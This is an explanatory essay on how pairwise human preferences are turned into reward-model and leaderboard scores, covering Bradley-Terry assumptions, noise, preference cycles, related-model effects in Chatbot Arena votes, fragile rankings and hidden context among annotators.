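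Ties are worth keeping because they separate indifference from disagreement. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) asked listeners which of two processed recordings they would prefer for everyday listening, and let them answer "no preference". The analysis separately measures how often listeners express a preference and which recording they favor. Listeners who can't tell two recordings apart and listeners who split evenly between them both favor neither recording overall, but only the second group expresses preferences.

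### What the zero and the unit mean

Adding 100 to every score leaves every gap between scores, and so every prediction, unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and a positive score doesn't mean an answer is good. Fang and colleagues list two common ways to fix the zero point, making the scores sum to zero or setting one chosen item's score to zero.

Reward model scores are even less constrained, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. One could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without contradicting any of the annotators' choices. If an answer about medicine scores 4 and a poem about a goldfish scores 2, we can't conclude from the comparisons that the medical answer is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this also makes it hard to set a minimum score for an acceptable answer. That project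 trains its model partly on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to provide an absolute standard.

The unit is harder to interpret. Suppose A is worth v_A to an annotator and B is worth v_B, and her impressions fluctuate by an amount t. How often she chooses A depends on (v_A − v_B)/t, so doubling both the difference in value and the noise doesn't change her behavior. The Bradley-Terry model sets t to one and reports this ratio as the gap between the two items' scores. In *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Koyejo states the main assumption of choice models, which is that how much more a person values one item than another is a function of how often they choose it.

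Chess ratings use the same scale multiplied by about 174, so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the seven-point gap between the two leading Gemini models in November 2026 would mean that people choose the leader's answers over the other model's 51% of the time. The gap would not show whether they preferred those answers slightly or strongly.

An annotator can choose consistently even when her preference is weak. For example, one annotator compares two copies of answer B, identical except that one lacks a comma. She thinks the comma barely matters, but she always notices it and always picks the correct copy. No finite gap between the two copies' scores is large enough to fit her choices, and every further comparison pushes the scores further apart.

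The other annotator strongly prefers B to A because A's two-week plan could hurt the patient, but he is distracted in 40% of comparisons and chooses at random in those. He picks B every time he is paying attention and half the time he is distracted, or 80% of the time in total, which gives a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. A chatbot trained on these two people's choices would therefore raise its score more by fixing a comma than by withholding dangerous advice.

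Statisticians can model wandering attention. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which studies choices that language models make, mixes a coin toss with the usual rule:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) · a/(a + b),

where α is the share of random choices. With α at 40%, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, however good it is. Such an annotator also breaks the product rule. If he chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time, the rule predicts 94% for A over C, which he can't reach.

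### Nearly certain choices

The logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so small percentage differences there become large score differences. A win rate of 95% means a score gap of 2.94, and 99% means 4.60. Going from 95% to 99% therefore adds 1.65 to the gap, while going from 50% to 54% adds only 0.16. If annotators choose A in 99 of 100 comparisons, mistakenly choosing B in one more of them would lower the gap from 4.60 to 3.89.

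*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows how this affects predictions about other pairs. In its example, people choose item I over K 99% of the time and K over J 2% of the time, so the product rule gives I a 67% chance against J. If one model slightly overestimates the first figure as 99.99%, it predicts 99.5% for I against J by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 96%. If another model slightly underestimates it as 98.01%, it predicts about 50%. The two models differ by under two points on I against K but by nearly fifty on I against J.

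*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing items whose scores are fairly close. People's choices vary most on these pairs, but the variation is useful because the model uses it to estimate the gap between the items' scores.

Near-certainty also causes trouble in training. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the concern that when choices are almost deterministic, direct preference optimization overfits them and ignores the penalty that should keep the language model near its starting point. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, question the step from pairwise preferences to a score for each answer. Their alternative, IPO, optimizes the probability of winning, which can't exceed one,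 instead of the unbounded log-odds. *Preference as Reward* objects that IPO restrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can still drift. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that slows the growth of the gap between the answers' scores.

### Scores as probabilities

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret the same formula differently. They assume that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution over possible outputs and chooses between two of them in proportion to their probabilities. Under this assumption, a perfectly trained reward model recovers the logarithm of that distribution, up to a constant. In the earlier example, the strengths 3.5, 1.5 and 1 become probabilities of 58.3%, 25% and 16.7%.

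Both readings predict the same choices, so comparisons can't show which is right, but they imply different uses for the scores. If a score measures value, the chatbot should always give answer A. If it is a log-probability, a chatbot that matches the annotator should give A 58% of the time and the other answers in their own proportions. Matching the annotator is attractive for poems, where people may want variety, but much less so for medical advice, because an annotator who sometimes picks a wrong answer doesn't want the chatbot to make the same mistake.

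Length also causes difficulty, because a language model computes a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces, so long texts are nearly always less probable than short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues built an artificial annotator from a model trained only on long sentences, and it chose short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time, whereas real annotators slightly prefer longer answers. Adjusting the probabilities for length reduced the artificial annotator's rate of choosing short sentences to about 5%, but it then no longer chose by unadjusted probability.

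### Other curves

A developer who doubts the logistic curve can try to learn the curve from the data. Yamasaki's method adjusts the scores and the curve in turn, holding one fixed while it adjusts the other. It requires only that a larger score gap never lowers the higher-scored item's chance of winning. The method improved predictions in tests that included football, baseball and tennis results.

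Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does something similar for language models and warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the scores. Even when the curve is unknown, enough varied comparisons determine the relative sizes of the gaps between answers, though not their unit, as well as the order of the answers. This is possible because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C.

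*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* represents the quality of each answer as a probability distribution. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. If other shapes are allowed, the distribution for an answer that divides annotators can have two peaks, whereas a single score would place the answer in the middle.

### When inconsistency shows strength of preference

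The consistency of people's choices is a fair guide to the strength of their preferences when the noise is about the same for every pair and comes from the difficulty of weighing the answers. A person who finds A slightly better will then waver more than one who finds it much better. In the small three-day retest of chatbot comparisons, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, which gives some support for this.

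Win rates are an unreliable guide to how much people prefer one output over another when some differences are easier to see than others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably find the model people like best from the order of their preferences alone. For example, one model might correct a factual error on one prompt while another improves the style on a different prompt, and each wins one comparison. Win rates contain more information than order, so if 95% of annotators choose the correction and 60% choose the better style, Bradley-Terry gives the correction the larger gap. But anyone can see better style, while only some annotators will know enough to spot the error, so the percentages could easily be reversed.

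Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, because people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds them most useful for strong preferences, where people nearly always make the same choice and the choices alone reveal little about how strong the preference is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compare times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, and train the model to give faster choices larger score gaps. In simulations, their method matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. However, the simulated annotators were built to answer faster when their preferences were stronger, and a real annotator may be slow just because the texts are long.

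Whitfill and Slocum asked people directly how strong their preferences were, collecting 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay for one response over another. These valuations are also noisy. If six people in ten prefer B and everyone follows their preference in 90% of choices, B wins 58% of the choices. With the same preferences, if the six price B higher only 60% of the time while the other four still price their preferred response higher 90% of the time, B gets the higher price in only 40% of valuations.

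*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in hundreds of experiments on gambles. In 70% to 80% of them, people favored the safer option more often when choosing than when naming values, a pattern many researchers had taken as a sign that stable preferences don't exist. After allowing for noise and for differences between people, the team found that 80% to 90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences. A stricter test, which used choices and valuations from the same people, rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data, but people weren't consistently more cautious in either task. That test assumed normally distributed noise, so a rejection could mean that the preferences were unstable or that the noise had a different distribution.

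## Whether real votes fit one score per item

People's choices can fail to fit a single score per item in two ways. They can form a cycle, in which most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. They can also fit a ranking but break the product rule for odds. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 65% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but multiplying the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C gives 77.8% for A over C, not 65%.

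*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a test that detects both problems. The test adds the log-odds of A over B, of B over C, and of C over A. Bradley-Terry scores can fit the choices exactly if and only if the total is zero around every such loop. In the example, the total is 0.847 + 0.405 − 0.619, or about 0.63.

A different curve wouldn't fit this example either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, under which A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Every model that adds the same kind of independent noise to one score per item satisfies this condition, whatever its curve. A beats C only 65% of the time but beats B 70% of the time, so none of these models fits. If A beat C 72% of the time, Bradley-Terry would still be wrong, but some other curve could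 fit.

### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. Tversky used five gambles, each offering a chance to win money. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by one twenty-fourth and the prize became a little smaller. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. They would then prefer each gamble to the next one, and the last to the first.

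Eighteen students took a pretest, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed this pattern. These eight chose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, over five weekly sessions, and played some of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By his test, five of the eight had intransitive preferences.

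In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in that test. With the test corrected, transitive preferences were a poor fit for only one of the eight students. Ranyard and colleagues later used a more accurate method and found a poor fit for three.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection, that someone's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. In their example, a student regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, and she always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays, she ranks the places A, B, C. On Wednesdays, when she teaches in another building, she ranks them B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Her preferences are transitive on any one day, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

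Changing one's mind can't explain every pattern of choices. A single ranking can put A over B, B over C, or C over A, but not all three. So if someone always chooses by some ranking, even a different one each time, the percentages for choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%. The adviser's add up to exactly 200%. Another adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%, reaches 210%. No mixture of rankings could produce those percentages, even though his majority choices form no cycle.

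Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit, known as the triangle inequality, to many existing sets of choices, including Tversky's. They found violations no more often than the 5% or so expected by chance. Ranyard and colleagues report that later Bayesian analyses of Tversky's experiment and four replications found strong evidence against any mixture of rankings for about a quarter of the participants. Tversky had selected his own participants for their tendency to make cyclic choices, so that figure is probably too high for people in general. Some people seem to have cyclic preferences between gambles, but most don't show them reliably even with gambles designed to produce them.

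Nobody can run the same test on ordinary preference data for chatbots, because annotators rarely judge the same two answers even twice.

### Cycles from pooling people

Different people can produce a cycle in the same way as the adviser on different days. Suppose three equal groups of annotators compare the answers to the patient's question. The first group wants as much practical help as possible and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares most about safety and ranks them B, C, A, because A's plan could do harm. The third dislikes hedging and ranks them C, A, B, because C gives a single clear instruction, A gives a clear plan, and B begins with "it depends".

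Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each majority is 67%, but all three answers win equally often overall, so Bradley-Terry predicts 50% for every pair.

*Multiple latent orderings* traces this problem to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and then to Condorcet. To address it, the paper fits several sets of Bradley-Terry scores at once, each accounting for a share of the choices. It mostly studies choices made by language models, but it also fits human answers to the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Fitting the human answers took the equivalent of about 2.6 sets of scores.

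A full cycle requires the groups to be nearly balanced, but the product rule can give the wrong odds even when they aren't. If 60% of annotators belong to the first group and 20% to each of the others, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The majorities follow the ranking A, B, C. But the product rule predicts that A will beat C 94% of the time, so a developer who had never compared A with C directly would badly overestimate how much annotators agree that A is better than C.

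### Near-copies

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu described a case in which the product rule for odds should fail for a single person, even without a cycle in her preferences. She chooses among two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and a recording of a Debussy quartet. Suppose she picks the first symphony recording over the quartet 50% of the time and the second over the quartet 48% of the time, since choosing between the symphony and the quartet is mostly a matter of mood. By the product rule, she should pick the first symphony recording over the second only 52% of the time. But those two recordings differ in only a few details, so if the first has slightly better sound, she may pick it nearly every time. The red bus and blue bus example is a later version of this one.

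Language models come in families of near-copies, because developers release new versions and several sizes of the same model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for Debreu's effect in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs of models by how closely the two were related. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

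log-odds of A over B = k(s_A − s_B).

Unrelated models have a k of 1. A higher k means the votes between two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Pair of models | Multiplier, 2023–24 (95% interval) | Slope, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
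| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated models | 1 (by definition) | 0.99 | 1 (by definition) |

The slopes come from a check that doesn't require fitting any scores. For each pair of models, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. If the product rule holds, the direct figures should rise one for one with the implied figures, giving a slope of 1. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%.

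Bradley-Terry works very well for unrelated models, where the slope is 0.99. Although the votes come from a huge number of people asking about whatever they liked, the odds multiply almost exactly on average. Individual pairs still scatter around the predictions more than chance alone would explain.

The ranking also changed little when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for family relationships. No model moved by more than eight points or three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models had little influence on the original scores.

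The error matters more to a developer deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, estimating the new version's win rate over the old one from 1,000 votes against unrelated opponents gave a typical error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points from 1,000 direct votes between the two versions. More votes against other opponents would hardly reduce the 3.0-point error, because most of it comes from the product rule itself.

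### Why relatives get more decisive votes

Bakshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on Thurstone's model, which usually treats the noise in a voter's impressions of two items as independent. If the two noises have a correlation of ρ instead, and each has variance σ², the variance of their difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

Suppose two versions of a chatbot both write in bullet points. A voter who hates bullet points thinks less of both answers, so the dislike cancels out when the voter compares them. This leaves less noise in the comparison, so the better version wins more often for the same gap in quality. If the noise is uncorrelated between unrelated models, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of 1 − 1/1.37², or about 0.47, between versions of one model. The true correlation is probably higher, because even unrelated chatbots train on much of the same data.

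We can't tell from the votes whether this happens within each voter. Some voters may like bullet points while others dislike them, and pooling their votes would produce the same percentages.

Voters also called ties more often between related models, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. It seems that people often can't tell two related models apart, but tend to agree on the winner when they can. The multipliers therefore depend on how ties are treated, and they fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 when Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both sides.

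A replication on 135,634 votes from 2025, covering 53 newer models, found an effect in the same direction. Its three multipliers together differ significantly from 1, but with so few votes, the evidence for any one kind of relationship is weak. In these newer votes, the similarity of two models' wording predicted the effect so well that knowing their family added almost nothing, whereas in the older votes family still mattered after accounting for wording. In both sets of votes, similar wording or formatting predicted the effect better than similar meaning did.

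Arena's votes can't test Luce's axiom on menus of three answers, so Bakshi and colleagues collected 138,400 judgments from four AI judges. When the third answer was a near-copy of one of the other two, rather than an unrelated answer of similar strength, the odds of judges choosing the other answer over the copied one were about 10% higher. This is the red-bus effect, but it nearly disappeared when the team compared choices within the same prompt. An answer and its near-copy tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling prompts can create the effect even if every individual choice follows the axiom.

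That is also a reason for caution about reward models. An Arena score describes a chatbot across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Two answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt are very closely related, so the problem could be worse for reward models. Bakshi and colleagues tested for it in human comparisons of summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for summaries from the same system, but only 1.02 in the part of the data used for training. They call the test inconclusive.

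### Limited attention

Xing attributes the misfit to how much annotators notice. If they split evenly between two answers, Bradley-Terry treats the answers as equally good, but the annotators may have missed the one difference that mattered, such as the danger in A's two-week plan.

Xing's formula also multiplies the gap in value by a number for each pair, which here represents attention, and adds a term for habits such as favoring the first answer. If attention were the same for every pair and these habits were absent, attention would only stretch or squeeze the scores. When attention varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose A is truly better than B and B is truly better than C, and annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because C's fault is obvious next to B. The majority is correct for every pair, but with 100 comparisons per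 pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first.

More votes of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they reveal only the product of attention and value.

To see whether real votes have this problem, Xing took 57,477 Arena votes, dropped the ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Scores could not represent 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

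The misfit is real but tiny. Using one score per model loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, compared with a full bit for guessing a fair coin toss. No single trio of models stands out as a cycle, and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win each. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

Bakshi and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the attention account, because near-copies should be hard to tell apart and so get less decisive votes, but they get more decisive ones. The objection is fair if attention depends on how similar two answers are overall. But a difference between two otherwise identical texts can be very easy to spot, as with the missing comma. Xing's formula allows for this because the attention number can be high for near-copies. However, that number can take any value for any pair, so votes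 can't be evidence against the formula without an independent measure of attention.

### Models that drop the single score

Developers who expect cycles can use a model that is able to represent them. In the general preference model, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each answer's score with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has two. If A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

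log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

This product is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping A and B changes only its sign. If every item's second number is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

A second number per item lets the model represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors. Rock can have the vector (1, 0), scissors (−0.5, 0.866) and paper (−0.5, −0.866). For rock against scissors, the formula gives 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. Scissors against paper gives the same result, (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866, as does paper against rock. Each therefore beats the next 70% of the time. Scaling up all the vectors by the same factor would bring this rate as close to 100% as one likes.

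The three vectors can be drawn as arrows from the center of a circle, evenly spaced around it. Each item beats any other whose arrow is less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. Longer vectors add together the effects of several such circles, and with enough circles the model can represent any pattern of pairwise odds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they built from a dataset of rated answers, for example by using honesty to decide one comparison and helpfulness to decide another. It predicted 100% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry, which shows that it can learn a cycle when there is one. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, it beat Bradley-Terry by 7.44 percentage points with a small language model and by 1.34 with a larger one. This improvement doesn't show that annotators'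 preferences contain cycles, because choosing the better of two answers never requires a cycle.

The effect on chatbots trained this way is less clear. After three rounds of training with the smaller preference model, chatbots that used vectors beat a reference model in 45.6% of GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, compared with 42.1% for chatbots that used Bradley-Terry scores. But the chatbots that used vectors gave longer answers, and after an adjustment for length they did worse, at 36.1% against 40.0%.

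Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the general preference model cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. A single circle cannot represent one, because the arrows for rock, paper and scissors surround the center and no other arrow has all three within half a turn on the same side. Adding circles helps, but for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an overall winner.

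Their hybrid reward-cyclic model adds an ordinary score back in:

log-odds of A over B = (s_A − s_B) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

With vectors of length one, the second part can shift the log-odds by at most 1 in either direction. A fourth option scoring 2 higher than rock, paper and scissors would therefore beat each of them at least 73% of the time, and the cycle among those three would stay the same.

On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the test, the hybrid beat the best of the other models by 1.23 points with a small language model and 0.85 with a larger one. With the larger one, plain Bradley-Terry scored 70.10% and the general preference model 70.08%. The hybrid's advantage is small enough that design details matter as much. In one version, removing a constraint that the theory calls for raised the average by 0.58 points.

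Such models barely improve predictions of Arena's votes. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model with four extra numbers for each chatbot and tested it on held-out votes. It reduced the prediction error by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of chatbots that were missing from the training data. Their own correction for related chatbots, with six extra numbers in total, reduced the error by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better. This correction helped because they specified in advance which pairs were likely to be unusual.

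These findings are compatible. A reward model reads the text of each answer, and giving each answer more than one number may help the model learn even if nobody's preferences are cyclic. Arena ranks whole chatbots, and one score per chatbot appears to capture almost everything in their average results over thousands of prompts.

### How few votes decide first place

A preference model can fit the votes well and still leave the top of a ranking in doubt. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked language model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two language models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the result.

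Removing two votes from the same set of 57,477 Arena votes that Xing used moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one and 45th in the other. Upsets like these change the fitted scores most.

Arena's rankings of image-reading and web-design models were also fragile. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader in the first, and removing 18 of 10,501 changed it in the second. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, was more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. But it compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the leader harder to change, even without better questions or annotators.

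The search looks for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost certainly not change it. The result shows that the top two scores were practically equal, so their order carried little information. It doesn't show that the scores as a whole are unreliable.

The two leaders were also versions of the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, and two votes about other chatbots determined which ranked first. The two Gemini 4 models that led Arena in late November 2026 are also related. Arena now has millions more votes, so a couple of upsets would move their scores far less, but direct votes between the two are still better evidence of which people prefer.

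## What the scores mean when voters or circumstances differ

One score per chatbot fits Arena's votes well on average, but that fit doesn't show what a score measures when voters want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the model that learns from them.

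A typical reward model receives only the prompt and the two answers, so the annotator's identity is usually hidden context, as are their mood, the standard they apply and what they know about medicines.

Developers sometimes create hidden context themselves. For Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, annotators were asked to pick the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. When a reward model is trained on both halves together, its data doesn't include which criterion the annotator used for each comparison.

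### Win rates in place of average value

Suppose we could measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each answer to the patient's question is worth to the people judging it. The larger group of judges wants practical help, while the smaller group takes medicines that make A's plan dangerous for them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of people | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
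| Average value | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Suppose everyone always chooses the answer they value more, and 60% choose A over B, 60% A over C, and 60% B over C. A has the highest average win rate, and Bradley-Terry ranks it first, even if A is worthless to 40% of people and B is nearly ideal for everyone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up and there are enough comparisons, Bradley-Terry scores rank items by their Borda count, which is an item's average probability of winning against the other items. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

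The proof relies on the fact that the best-fitting scores make each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose A won more often than B but had an equal or lower score. The model would then predict that A does no better than B against any third item and wins at most half of its comparisons with B. So A's predicted wins couldn't exceed B's, which contradicts the actual results.

A Borda count uses only an answer's place in each person's ranking. B is in the middle of everyone's ranking whether it is worth 0.9 or 0.1 to them, so the votes and B's score are the same in both cases. But B has the highest average value if it is worth 0.9 to everyone and the lowest if it is worth 0.1. No method that uses only these votes could distinguish the two cases, however many votes it had.

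Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry recovers the order of average values if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This could be true of small random errors in reading, but it is less likely when people have different needs. In their example, a chatbot advises college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on the users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but could leave a few low-income students without a way to pay for college.

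Average value isn't obviously the right goal either, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Borda counts limit how much influence a person gains by caring intensely.

They also give annotators a reason to lie. If the smaller group pretends to prefer B to C, B wins all its comparisons with C and its average win rate rises to 70%. B overtakes A, and the smaller group gets an answer it values at 0.9 instead of one it values at 0. This lie raises the average value from 0.6 to 0.9, but other lies could lower it.

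### How the choice of pairs changes the order

The Borda theorem assumes that annotators see every pair equally often. In the original example, the order does not depend on this assumption, because every pair splits 60 to 40 in favor of the same ranking. The assumption does matter for the insincere votes. The smaller group would cast the same votes if it honestly valued C at 0.5.

With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 140 times and A wins 120 times, so B ranks first. If annotators instead compare A with B 400 times and the other pairs 100 times each, A wins 300 times and B wins 260 times, so A ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed. A leads whenever annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

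Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain why in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* When no set of scores can match all the win rates, training finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the resulting errors can be large. The paper assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry rule, choosing more consistently when the difference in value is larger. Suppose 97% of people value a popular answer at 1, a passable one at 0.2 and a niche one at 0, while the remaining 3% value the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. Suppose also that people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

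The passable answer then beats the popular one 3.2% of the time, and the niche answer beats the popular one 3.6% of the time. If annotators hardly ever compare the passable and niche answers with each other, the niche answer gets the higher score, even though the passable answer would win 71% of those comparisons and is worth more than six times as much on average.

This matters only when the chatbot can't give the popular answer. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point can stop it from giving an answer that it rarely gave before, so it must choose between the other two. The example therefore requires the compared answers to differ a lot from what the chatbot normally writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the error can be when the compared answers match what the chatbot normally writes.

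They also worry that Arena's uneven choice of pairs could distort its ranking. Reweighting the votes should largely prevent this, but it can't correct for which models are included in the ranking. With the insincere votes, adding three copies of A would put A ahead of B even if annotators saw every pair equally often, because B usually loses to A and would now face A or one of its copies in four out of five comparisons.

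### What no method can recover from single anonymous choices

How consistently people choose is some indication of how much they care, but Gölz and colleagues prove that this information isn't enough if each person makes only one comparison.

In a simple case, 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. If people are as consistent as in the previous example, every answer, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. No method could then pick out the special answer from the votes, although its average value is two and a half times that of any other.

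Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the best average value and the average value a method achieves its distortion. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. In these examples β is 5, and the limit is about 2.53. Several comparisons from each person could help, because people who choose the special answer once will tend to choose it again. But Bradley-Terry ignores who made which choice, so it can't use that pattern.

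Single choices also don't reveal why people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many judgments of the same answers to open-ended questions. For some pairs, the annotators spread almost evenly over all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. An even split can come from two groups with fixed, opposing preferences, from people who waver, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases.

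Asking the same people twice can separate lasting disagreement from wavering. Suppose 60% of choices favor output A over output B, so two different people disagree 48% of the time. If each person always repeats their choice, the split reflects two groups with stable preferences. If everyone instead independently has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, people also contradict themselves 48% of the time. This test assumes that people don't repeat their first choice just because they remember it. Letting people abstain then shows how many have no preference.

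According to Saravanan and colleagues, a developer can average out wavering, but should consider serving lasting camps separately and asking more questions when many people abstain. Even with both additions, the developer couldn't learn that B is worth 0.9 in the worked example.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training reward models to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version uses a bell curve, and the other spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. The predicted chance that annotators choose answer A over answer B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's.

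In a test on HH-RLHF, the model was not told which question each annotator had answered. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in values when the model learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness comparisons. When it learned from both together, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that information was missing from the data.

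The spread can also be used to keep a reward model from preferring harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with fixed values did so for 32.1% when they compared the answers' averages, but for 13.4% when they compared the low ends of the distributions, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. An answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide spread, so judging it by the low end gives it a lower score.

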